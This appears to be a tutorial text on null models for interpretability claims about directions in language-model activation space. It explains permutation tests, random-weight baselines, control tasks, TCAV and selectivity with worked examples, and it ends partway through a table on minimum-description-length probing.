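# Null models for claims about directions in activation space

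## What is a null model, and what can be claimed about a direction?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers encode. Researchers in this field often report that a direction inside a network stands for a concept, such as the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a review or the refusal of a request. They have to compare that direction with something, because a computer will return a direction for almost any data. The comparison might use random directions, shuffled data or an untrained network. A null model is the procedure for producing these comparison results, and the choice of procedure limits what the researchers can conclude.

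### Activations, directions and probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a vector for every token, often containing a few thousand numbers. This vector is called an *activation*, and it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* is a vector u of length one in that space. Projecting an activation h onto u means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, u·h, is a single number that measures how far the point lies along the direction. Much of the field works from the linear representation hypothesis. In the version in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the presence of a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and projecting onto that direction detects it.

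Truth makes a convenient example. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements that are plainly true or plainly false, many of them of the form "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Take a thousand such statements, half of them true. Run each through a network and store the activation at one middle layer, at the full stop that ends the sentence, where information about the whole statement is likely to sit. The result is two clouds of five hundred points. The simplest way to get a direction out of them is to subtract the average of the false cloud from the average of the true one and scale the result to length one:

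θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, u = θ / ‖θ‖

This is the *difference-of-means direction*. To classify a new statement, one projects its activation onto u and checks whether the resulting score is above or below a threshold. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) puts the threshold midway between the average scores of the two classes.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that provides another way to find a direction. It learns a vector w and an offset b from labelled examples, and it labels a statement true when w·h + b is greater than zero. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary between the clouds, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) calls this perpendicular direction the "truth direction". The name could therefore refer to either of two directions, which may differ.

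Marks and Tegmark explain why, and a version with two dimensions is enough to see it. Suppose every activation has the form

h = t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1)

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f is some unrelated property, say how common the city's name is, which varies equally in both classes. The property f averages out, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). But projecting onto (1, 0) gives t + f, and f will cause mistakes. A probe does better by learning (1, −1), because projecting onto that vector cancels f and leaves exactly t. The two directions lie 45 degrees apart. (Marks and Tegmark get from one to the other by multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes, which is the classical method of linear discriminant analysis.)

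We can also try to change a false statement into a true one by adding a vector to its activation. Adding (2, 0) moves t from −1 to +1 and leaves f unchanged. Adding (1, −1), the best direction for reading truth in this toy case, also moves t to +1 but lowers f by 1, so it is a worse direction for changing truth.

Researchers make such changes inside real networks too. *Steering* means adding a multiple of the direction while the network runs; *ablation* means removing whatever lies along it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the two operations compactly:

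steering: h′ = h + αu

ablation: h′ = h − (u·h)u

The number α sets how strongly the activation is pushed along u. To test the truth direction, one would add αu while the network processes "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and measure whether the probability of the answer TRUE rises relative to FALSE. Ablation sets the projection to zero, which may be an unusual value for that network. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the projection with its average over a suitable dataset, as the glossary of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes.

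### Five claims about one direction

A researcher who has computed u may want to make any of several claims about it. These claims sound alike in a paper's abstract, but different facts would make each one false.

The most modest claim is the *existence claim*, that true and false statements differ enough in their projections onto u that one can sort new statements by them. This claim relates activations to labels and does not imply that the network uses that relation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction with refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but it does not follow that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

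A second claim, about origin, is that training produced the direction. This could be false even when the existence claim is true. A network with random weights also turns different words into different activations, so its activations may preserve any information that a statement's words contain about its truth. The direction would then exist without training having produced it.

Another claim is *specificity*, meaning that the direction carries or controls truth and not something else. A direction that seems to read truth may instead read a concept that correlates with truth in the data. Marks and Tegmark give the example of "close association". Paris and France often occur together in text, so "Paris is in France" is both true and a pairing of closely associated names, and a direction for association would sort such statements nearly as well as a direction for truth. Adding "not" separates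 the two concepts, because "Paris is not in France" pairs the same names but is false. In steering, any push of the same size might have disrupted the computation enough to change the answer. High accuracy cannot establish that a direction controls behaviour. That requires an intervention, and even then Joshi and colleagues allow only the conclusion that intervening at this place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested.

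The *uniqueness claim* is that no other direction does the same job. Writers often imply it without any argument by using the word "the", as in "the truth direction". In the toy example, (1, 0) and (1, −1) both separate true from false to some degree. For steering, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects.

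Finally, one may claim a *geometric relation* between two directions, for instance that the direction for truth is perpendicular to the direction for refusal. The meaning of such an angle depends on the angle that two arbitrary directions in the same space would form.

None of these claims follows from the existence claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that a classifier may separate the values of a concept even when no consistent direction exists for manipulating it. Some papers nevertheless use evidence for one claim to support another, a recurring error that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a mismatch between estimand and claim. The estimand is the quantity a method sets out to measure.

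### What a null model keeps and what it destroys

Suppose the difference-of-means direction sorts 92 percent of new city statements correctly. Whether that is impressive depends on what else would reach 92 percent. Intuition is a poor guide in spaces with this many dimensions. For example, a linear probe can fit any labels, even meaningless ones, on its training examples once activations have at least as many dimensions as there are examples (barring coincidences in the data).

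A null model generates results in which the claimed structure is absent and everything else is kept the same, as far as possible. The idea is older than language models. *Null models in network neuroscience* (Váša and Mišić, 2022) describes how researchers studying brain networks preserve some properties of a network and systematically randomize others. Any null model is therefore defined by what it keeps and what it removes. The comparison can test only what the null model removes, because properties shared by the real and null results can't explain why the real result exceeds the null ones.

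We can compare the 92 percent with the results of two null models. The first shuffles the labels "true" and "false" among the thousand statements and repeats the whole analysis, from the two averages to the accuracy on new statements. This breaks the link between each statement and its truth value but keeps the network, the activations and the number of true statements. The second leaves the labels in place and replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. This removes what the network learned but keeps the words, their link with the labels, the architecture and the method of analysis.

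Suppose further that whoever wrote the statements took the wrong countries from a short list, so that a few country names appear mostly in false statements. With shuffled labels, accuracy stays around 50 percent and never exceeds 56. With random weights it often exceeds 90, because activations in a random network still differ from word to word, and the country names alone are enough to classify most statements correctly. The 92 percent is therefore far above the accuracy with shuffled labels but within the range that random networks reach. The shuffled labels rule out the hypothesis that activations are unrelated to truth values, while the random networks show that the relation can arise without learning. The 92 percent accuracy therefore supports an existence claim but gives no support to a claim about origin.

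Váša and Mišić arrange null models on a spectrum, from liberal ones that control few properties to conservative ones that reproduce many. Some null models do nest in this way. For example, a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations keeps everything that an arbitrary random vector keeps, and more. But shuffled labels and random weights can't be ranked this way, because each keeps something that the other destroys. Control tasks, in which a probe has to memorize random answers, keep yet another combination of properties. Researchers should therefore choose a null model that fits their claim, rather than default to the most conservative one. Because "different nulls answer different questions," *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which one they chose.

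### From null results to a p-value

The comparison above went by eye. To put a number on it, one first picks a test statistic, a single quantity that grows as the finding gets stronger. For a probe this may be accuracy on new statements; for steering it may be the rise in the probability of TRUE. Call its value in the real analysis the observed result. Then one draws B times from the null model, runs the same analysis on each draw and records the same statistic. The *Monte Carlo p-value* is

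p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If none of 999 label shuffles reaches 92 percent, p is 1/1000, or 0.001. If 31 of 99 random networks reach 92 percent or more, p is 32/100, or 0.32. Ties count as "at least as large", so they raise p. This matters for accuracy because it changes in discrete steps, which makes ties more likely.

The 1 has an exact justification. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed result is one more draw from the same source as the B null results, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 results. The numerator is that rank, counting from the top. The chance that the observed result comes first is therefore 1/(B + 1), the chance that it comes first or second is 2/(B + 1), and so on, which is how a p-value should behave. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) similarly explains that, for shuffles,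 adding 1 amounts to counting the original arrangement of the labels among the draws.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the 1 produces too many false positives. With 20 draws, the naive p-value is the number of null results that reach the observed value, divided by 20. It meets the usual cutoff of 0.05 when that number is zero or one. Under the null hypothesis, this happens with probability 2/21, or about 9.5 percent, nearly double the intended rate. With the correct formula, the number must be zero, which happens with probability 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If shuffles can repeat, the correct formula is slightly conservative, but less so as the number of possible arrangements grows, and for a thousand statements that number is enormous.

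The formula also means that p can never be lower than 1/(B + 1), so "p = 0.001" after 999 draws may only mean that the researcher stopped at 999. This minimum becomes a practical problem when someone tests many directions. Phipson and Smyth, who wrote for geneticists, imagine testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. The naive fraction would be exactly zero for about 30 genes even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could fix this, because zero times 30,000 is still zero. In interpretability, looking for 25 concepts in each of 40 layers makes 1,000 tests. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) multiplies every p by 1,000, so each test needs at least 20,000 draws to get below 0.05. A researcher who only wants to report the best layer for one concept can use fewer draws by scoring each null draw at its own best layer too.

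A small p-value does not imply a large effect. With enough statements, an accuracy of 56 percent can have a p-value of 0.001 against shuffled labels, so papers should report the observed result and the spread of the null results alongside the p-value.

A small p is evidence only against the null model that produced it. It is the probability that results generated by that model would be at least as large as the one observed. If shuffling the labels gives p = 0.001, the researcher may reject the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated. They may still be related through truth, close association or a careless choice of country names. Shuffling doesn't simulate any of these alternatives, so raising B from 999 to a million would not help rule them out. A null model may also destroy more than intended. Random weights, for example, may change the typical size of the activations as well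 as remove what the network learned, and a difference in the statistic could then come from size alone.

A large p also needs cautious interpretation. *Modeling* (2022), a philosophical paper on null models in ecology, objects to treating a null model as accepted until someone rejects it. In the city example, a p of 0.32 against random networks means this accuracy on these statements does not distinguish the trained network from an untrained one. The trained network may still have learned a lot about truth, and statements with better-chosen countries could reveal it.

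## What does a test with permuted labels show?

Shuffling the labels "true" and "false" among the city statements is an example of a *permutation test*. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe it as a way to assess whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. Computational biologists had already used it extensively by then. For a direction in activation space, the test can support an existence claim. It is easy to run, but several common mistakes make a direction look better than it is.

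### Repeating the whole analysis

Suppose a researcher has a model's activations for 1,000 statements at 32 layers. She trains a probe at each layer on 800 of the statements, tunes the regularization (a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small), and reports the best layer's accuracy on the other 200. The permutation test then goes as follows.

1. Record the reported accuracy, which is the observed result.
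2. Shuffle the labels among the statements and leave the activations alone.
3. Train new probes on the shuffled labels, at every layer and token position that she tried the first time, and tune the regularization again.
4. Score these probes on the held-out statements and keep the accuracy at whichever layer is now the best.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and compute the Monte Carlo p-value.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a variant of the permuted-label test. Its probes predict beliefs about the hidden state of a random process from a model's activations. The null version shuffles the beliefs among the training examples only, refits the probe with the same settings and scores it on an unshuffled test split. This is also a valid test, because it still breaks the link between activations and beliefs that the probe would have to learn.

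*Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that skipping step 3 changes the hypothesis. Keeping the finished probe and shuffling only the labels of the test statements saves all the training time, but it tests whether that particular probe does better than chance, rather than whether any classifier can be learned that does. The paper recommends shuffling the labels first and then repeating the whole procedure, including training.

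Whether the direction is rebuilt for each shuffle can change the strength of the evidence. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that orders 75 social roles in five levels, from micro to macro. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the labels were shuffled but the direction was held fixed. It was weaker when the direction was rebuilt for each shuffle, because a direction built to separate the two ends of a list will separate them to some extent under any labelling.

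Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how often a related shortcut produces false positives on simulated activations. The probe was meant to detect benchmark contamination by separating test questions that a model saw in training from questions it did not see. In simulations without contamination, resampling the questions while keeping the fitted probe gave false positives in up to 8.7 percent of runs, against an intended 5 percent. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave false positives in 2.0 to 2.5 percent of runs.

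Refitting need not be slow. Braun uses ridge regression, in which the held-out predictions are a linear function of the labels:

ŷ = Πy

The matrix Π depends on the activations and on how the data are split, but not on y, so the researcher can compute it once per layer, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles for 24 layers and 1,000 questions in each class take seconds on a laptop. But if the researcher tunes the penalty using the labels, Π changes with every shuffle and she has to recompute it each time.

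### Why training accuracy is worthless

The test scores probes on held-out statements because nearly any probe does well on the statements it has already seen. Take 400 statements and a layer with 4,096 numbers per activation, and stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X. If the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment, these 400 rows are linearly independent. The equation

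Xw = y

then has a solution w for every list y of 400 labels, each +1 or −1. Whatever the labels are, some probe classifies all 400 statements correctly.

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how far this goes. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

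The four corners of a square provide a simple check of the formula. With N = 4 and d = 2, it gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two put each pair of diagonally opposite corners in its own class, and no straight line can separate those classes.

When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, which is every labelling. When N = 2(d + 1), it gives exactly half of them. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194 points. The share it can fit drops sharply around 8,194 points, from about 98 percent at 8,000 to about 1 percent at 8,400.

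A permutation test on training accuracy would at least reveal the problem, which reporting the accuracy alone would not. The real labels and every shuffle would reach 100 percent, and because ties count toward the p-value, it would be 1.

The difference-of-means direction has the same weakness, even though it involves no fitting. Suppose the 400 activations are pure noise, spread equally over all 4,096 dimensions. The direction between the two class averages would still sort about 99.9 percent of these same activations correctly, because each activation is itself part of one of the averages. (Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which weakens the effect.)

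### Exchangeability, groups and templates

The hypothesis under test is that labels and activations are independent, so that knowing a statement's activation tells one nothing about its label. The p-value is valid if the labels are *exchangeable* under this hypothesis. That is, for every rearrangement σ that the researcher might draw,

(h₁, …, hₙ, y_σ(1), …, y_σ(n)) has the same distribution as (h₁, …, hₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)

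Phipson and Smyth state a condition slightly stronger than exchangeability, that the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis. The difference matters for balanced datasets. If a researcher decides in advance that 500 of 1,000 statements will be true, the labels are exchangeable but not independent, since any 999 of them determine the last one. Neither condition restricts the shape of the activations' distribution, which is useful because nobody knows that shape.

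Exchangeability fails when examples come in groups but the researcher shuffles them individually. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) provide an example in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, twenty introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?" and twenty practical requests, such as for recipes. They collected 100 answers to each and looked for features that were more active in the introspective answers than in the practical ones. For the null model, they shuffled individual answers between the two pools.

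But the hundred answers to a request for a soup recipe are all about soup, so a feature for soup is active in all of them. Shuffling answers individually spreads them almost evenly over the two pools, and the feature's two averages come out nearly equal. Shuffling whole prompts would put all hundred in the same pool and produce a much larger difference. In the extreme case, where all answers to a prompt have identical activations, shuffling answers individually makes the spread of the null results about ten times too small (the square root of 100). The largest real difference in the study was 22 times the average null result. Corrected for the extreme case, it would be only about 2 times the average, and the right figure probably lies between 2 and 22. Shuffling whole prompts would have been feasible, because 40 prompts can be divided into two sets of 20 in about 138 billion ways.

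When each group contains both labels, the labels should be shuffled only within groups. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) pairs each of 500 medical exam questions with one correct and one wrong answer, and keeps both versions of a question together in either the training or the test data. The matching null model would swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, which is similar to the sign randomization used for steering directions.

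Groups can also push accuracy below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Suppose a dataset contains ten statements about India, five of them true. If a random split puts four of the true ones and two of the false ones into the training data, a probe may learn that statements about India tend to be true. The test data then has one true statement and three false ones, so a probe that has learned this will get most of them wrong. Because the full dataset is balanced, any surplus of one label in the training data leaves a deficit of that label in the test data.

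Holding out one statement at a time is the extreme case. With 500 true and 500 false statements, the held-out statement's label is always the less common one among the remaining 999, by 499 to 500. A probe that finds no signal and predicts the more common label would score zero percent.

An accuracy of 45 percent therefore doesn't show that the network represents truth backwards, and 50 percent is not always the right baseline. The null results give a better baseline, provided the shuffles preserve whatever caused the dip. In the India example, the researcher has to shuffle within each country, because shuffling over the whole dataset would destroy the balance of five and five. She can instead put all statements about a country on the same side of the split.

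### Picking the best layer

Researchers usually try many layers and report the best one. Mishra and colleagues trained probes at every second layer of four language models and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Chance is 0.5. They also rewrote the questions in four styles and, for each model and style, reported the highest test-set score from any layer. With shuffled labels, the average over the layers should be close to 0.5, but the best layer will usually score higher by luck. Anyone who compared a real best-layer score with the shuffled average could therefore see a signal where there is none.

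The cure is a *null of maxima*. If a_ℓ is the accuracy at layer ℓ, the statistic is

T = max over ℓ of a_ℓ

and each shuffle contributes its own maximum over the same layers. In the example with 200 held-out statements, chance accuracy at one layer has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If 32 layers varied independently, the best of them would average about 57 percent under shuffled labels. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but nobody needs to work it out. Using the same shuffle at every layer carries the similarity over into the null results. Bonferroni's correction ignores the similarity and is therefore stricter than necessary.

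Brain researchers have long had the same problem of correcting for a search over settings. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* describes a classifier with ten settings for how many brain connections to use. In each of 10,000 shuffles, the researchers ran all ten settings and kept the highest accuracy. They then compared each of the ten real accuracies with the distribution of these highest accuracies, which gave ten p-values corrected for the search. Researchers can do the same with layers, token positions or SAE features. They can also avoid the problem by choosing the layer on data not used for the final score.

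### How many draws are enough?

With 20 shuffles, p cannot fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough for one test at the 0.05 level. Testing twelve layers with Bonferroni's correction raises the smallest possible p to 12/21, or about 0.57, so no result could be significant, however strong the signal. Reaching 0.05 then takes at least 239 shuffles. A null distribution of the maximum across layers needs fewer shuffles because it makes a single comparison for all twelve layers, and 20 can still give 0.048.

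Results of different strength can also share the minimum p-value. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports 200 shuffles for each of five representations. No shuffle matched any of the probes, so all five got p = 1/201, or 0.00498, even though some probes performed better than others.

Some researchers replace the ranking with a t-test, which has a different weakness. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits many probes to real labels and many to shuffled labels, then uses a t-test to compare the two average accuracies. Fitting more probes shrinks the p-value, so a difference of half a point can become significant without any new sentences. To guard against this, the study also requires the real-label average to exceed the shuffled-label average by 5 percent. That margin is cautious, because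 probes at a position before the critical part of the sentence had scored between −2.62 and +1.65 percent on the same scale.

### A statistic that hides the effect

Even a correct shuffle can be useless if the statistic is badly chosen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked their SAE features by z-scores. For each feature i they took the difference v_i between its average activations in two pools and computed

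z_i = (v_i − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v)

where the mean and standard deviation run over all of the roughly 32,000 features. (Their ranking averages two such scores.) This works for ranking features within one analysis. As a test statistic it fails, and they found that z-scores came out larger under random labels than under the real ones.

Shuffling the labels shrinks all the differences v_i, but it also shrinks their standard deviation. The z-score divides a difference by this standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage that the test is meant to detect. A permutation test with this statistic would still keep its false positive rate, but it could miss a very large effect.

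Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tested the largest raw difference instead. It was 31.55 for the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles, none of which reached the real value. A different feature topped their ranking, with a raw difference of 11.87. This does not invalidate the test, because it compares a maximum with other maxima. The top-ranked feature's difference is also well above the range of 0.60 to 3.34 that covers 95 percent of the null results, although shuffling single answers makes this range too narrow.

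### Concept activation vectors

A related test comes from image classification. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure whether a concept such as stripes matters to a network's recognition of zebras. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The vector perpendicular to its boundary is the *concept activation vector* v. For each zebra image x they then computed

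S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

Here ∇h(x) is the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the activation, so S(x) is the rate at which this score changes as the activation moves along v. The method, called TCAV, computes the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

Kim and colleagues recognized that even a random set of images would produce a vector. To screen out meaningless vectors, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. This null model varies the images the concept is contrasted with but keeps the concept's own images fixed. It measures whether the score is stable, which does not necessarily make it meaningful.

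A score of 0.5 is also a poor baseline for "no effect". *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the rest of the network is linear, moving along any fixed direction has the same effect on every image. The TCAV score is then 0 or 1 even for a random direction. The 500 vectors for stripes share their positive examples, so they tend to point in similar directions. All of them may score near 1 for reasons unrelated to stripes, in which case the t-test will give a highly significant result.

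Pfau and colleagues checked this on pairs of concept and class that seem unrelated, namely colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. TCAV's t-test declared the concept relevant at every layer they tested. They proposed a permutation test instead, which shuffles the concept labels among the images, trains a vector on each shuffle and compares the scores. They also replaced the gradient with the actual change in the network's output after a step along the vector, and called the combined method RCAV. For texture and sharks, they measured how often each combination of score and test gave a positive result before any correction for multiple tests:

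| Null comparison | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors from shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors of length one | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Both changes help, and the null comparison matters a lot. Pfau and colleagues attribute the t-test's failure to non-normal null vectors and an underestimate of the null scores' variance. The numbers are not exact false positive rates, because nobody knows whether this network ignores texture when it classifies sharks. After a Bonferroni correction, RCAV's figure fell from 13 percent to zero.

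Later users of TCAV have changed the comparison too. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes training 30 vectors per concept and comparing their scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. This replaces the assumed 0.5 with a measured baseline but keeps a t-test. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with the statistic. When a concept has little influence, S(x) stays near zero, and tiny fluctuations in v flip its sign. More examples make v more precise, but the share of positive signs can remain as unstable as before. The paper proposes replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that an S(x) near zero counts as about one half.

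### Any association is enough

Even without these errors, a small p-value may be evidence only that the activations and labels are not independent, as in the city example, where the country names were chosen carelessly. Any property that the activations reflect, such as statement length, can produce a small p-value if it is related to the labels.

Braun demonstrated this with simulated activations from two sets of questions that differed in a surface property. The simulation included no contamination, but a permutation test on the probe's raw accuracy rejected the null hypothesis in every run. Real datasets have the same flaw. Braun cites earlier work on WikiMIA, a benchmark for detecting whether a model saw a text in training. WikiMIA sorts texts by date, and texts from different years differ in topic and style, so a classifier can tell the two sets apart without access to the model.

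Shuffling labels destroys spurious associations along with genuine ones, so a probe that relies on either will beat the null results. Reports often claim more for the test than this. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind* presents its shuffles as a way to distinguish genuine alignment from spurious correlations, and Mishra and colleagues included shuffled labels as a check that their probe reads correctness "rather than spurious activation structure". But when Mishra and colleagues moved their probes from one set of medical exam questions to two others, AUROC dropped by 0.12 and 0.21, and they concluded that the signal depends partly on the dataset's structure. The shuffled labels could not have detected this, because they compare probes only within the original dataset.

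Shuffling labels only among statements that share a suspected confound, such as the country they mention, can control for that confound, but this requires knowing what to suspect. Collecting more statements does not help. With 10,000 held-out statements, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is half a percentage point, so a confound that raises accuracy to 51.5 percent will usually produce a significant result.

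## What does a control task add to permuted labels?

Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a powerful probe cannot predict them on held-out examples. A permutation test therefore cannot measure how much of a probe's score comes from memorization. Memorization can help even on new sentences, because words recur. A probe may learn in training that "Chicago" goes with a certain answer, then repeat that answer when "Chicago" appears in a new sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a comparison that measures how well a probe can score this way.

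### A random output for each word

Hewitt and Liang worked mainly on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They distinguish a word type, such as "bark" in the dictionary, from its tokens, the individual occurrences of "bark" in a text. To build a *control task*, they draw a random tag C(v) for every word type v and give all its tokens that same tag:

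f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

They draw the tags with roughly the frequencies of the real ones. Three short sentences are enough to compare this with a plain shuffle:

| Sentence | Real tags | Plain shuffle | Control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark. | noun, verb | noun, noun | verb, verb |
| Trees grow bark. | noun, verb, noun | noun, noun, verb | noun, noun, verb |
| Dogs grow. (held out) | noun, verb | verb, verb | verb, noun |

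The real tag of "bark" depends on its context, while its control tag is always "verb". A probe trained on the first two sentences can memorize that the control tag of "dogs" is "verb" and that of "grow" is "noun", and so get the held-out sentence right on the control task. Under the plain shuffle, the same strategy gets both held-out words wrong, and over many shuffles it does about as well as guessing.

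The network cannot have learned the control tags during its own training, because the researcher made them up afterwards. Accuracy on the control task therefore measures how well a probe can work out which word it is looking at and recall an arbitrary answer for it. The highest accuracy that memorizing allows is the share of held-out tokens whose type also occurs in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define

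selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control task tests the null hypothesis that the score reflects only the probe's ability to memorize word identity. This remains possible if selectivity is near zero, but large selectivity means that memorizing an arbitrary answer for each word would not have been enough to produce the score.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes had to choose among 45 tags and trained on almost 40,000 sentences. These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

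| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ on the control task. This difference suggests that the larger probe's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may come from its greater capacity. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights could all raise selectivity with little loss of tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

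The errors are consistent with this. The larger probe often tagged singular proper nouns that end in -s, like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the larger probe detects signs of plurality and signs of a proper noun separately and combines them itself.

A more selective probe can be less accurate, however. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 percent accuracy, and 93.0 percent on the control. A simpler bilinear probe was more selective but reached only 89.0 percent on the real task. Some of the grammatical information may be available only to non-linear probes, and a researcher who insisted on high selectivity would miss it.

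Selectivity also reversed a comparison between layers. Several studies had found that probes tag more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, with 97.2 percent against 96.6. But its selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so probes may find it easier to read the word's identity there and use it as a shortcut. In his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt is careful about this explanation and says that the result "merely reopens the question". He is right to be cautious, because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points between the layers while real accuracy fell by only 0.6. Selectivity can rise just because a layer loses information about which word is present, even if it represents parts of speech no better.

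### What selectivity leaves untested

A selective probe may still detect the wrong concept. Suppose that true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than false ones, and that a probe detects only length. It will do well on the real labels but no better than chance on a control task that gives each city a random label, because random labels are unrelated to length. Its selectivity will be as high as its accuracy allows, although it carries no information about truth beyond what length provides.

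A control task can fail to detect a confound even when the confound consists of particular words. In the earlier example, the false statements took their countries from a short list, so a probe can exploit the confound by learning to answer "false" for those few countries. A control task that gives each country a random label is much harder, because the probe has to memorize a separate answer for every country in the dataset. The probe could therefore be much more accurate on the real task than on the control task even if it used only the country names.

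Selectivity also cannot establish that the network uses the direction. The researcher changes the labels after storing the activations, which does not affect the network's computation.

### Objections and alternatives

Some researchers doubt that a probe's capacity is a problem at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a tag T and an activation R:

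I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss can't fall below H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, regardless of its size. On this view, asking whether the representation encodes a structure or the probe has learned it is a "false dichotomy".

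The argument has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues draw themselves. Different sentences practically always produce different activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the original sentence does. Information alone then gives no reason to probe the network instead of the text. They therefore propose *control functions*, which keep the real labels and degrade the activations. One such function c replaces each activation with a fixed vector for its word type. The *gain* is the information lost in the replacement:

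gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For the language model BERT, they estimated a positive gain on part-of-speech tagging in only five of eleven languages. Word identity alone was nearly enough to predict the real labels, which no control task could reveal. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends control tasks. It argues that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the representations if the control is random, and recommends a random control for choosing a probe even when the goal is to estimate information.

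The objection is weaker for claims about directions, because these claims are about whether a concept can be read in a simple way, and a more powerful probe would test something else. Pimentel and colleagues also see a need to define ease of extraction more formally.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure how easily a probe learns a set of labels. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1 percent of them uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total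 number of bits is small if the probe needs few examples to become accurate.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo comparison using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the labels without any probe would take more than 5,000 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
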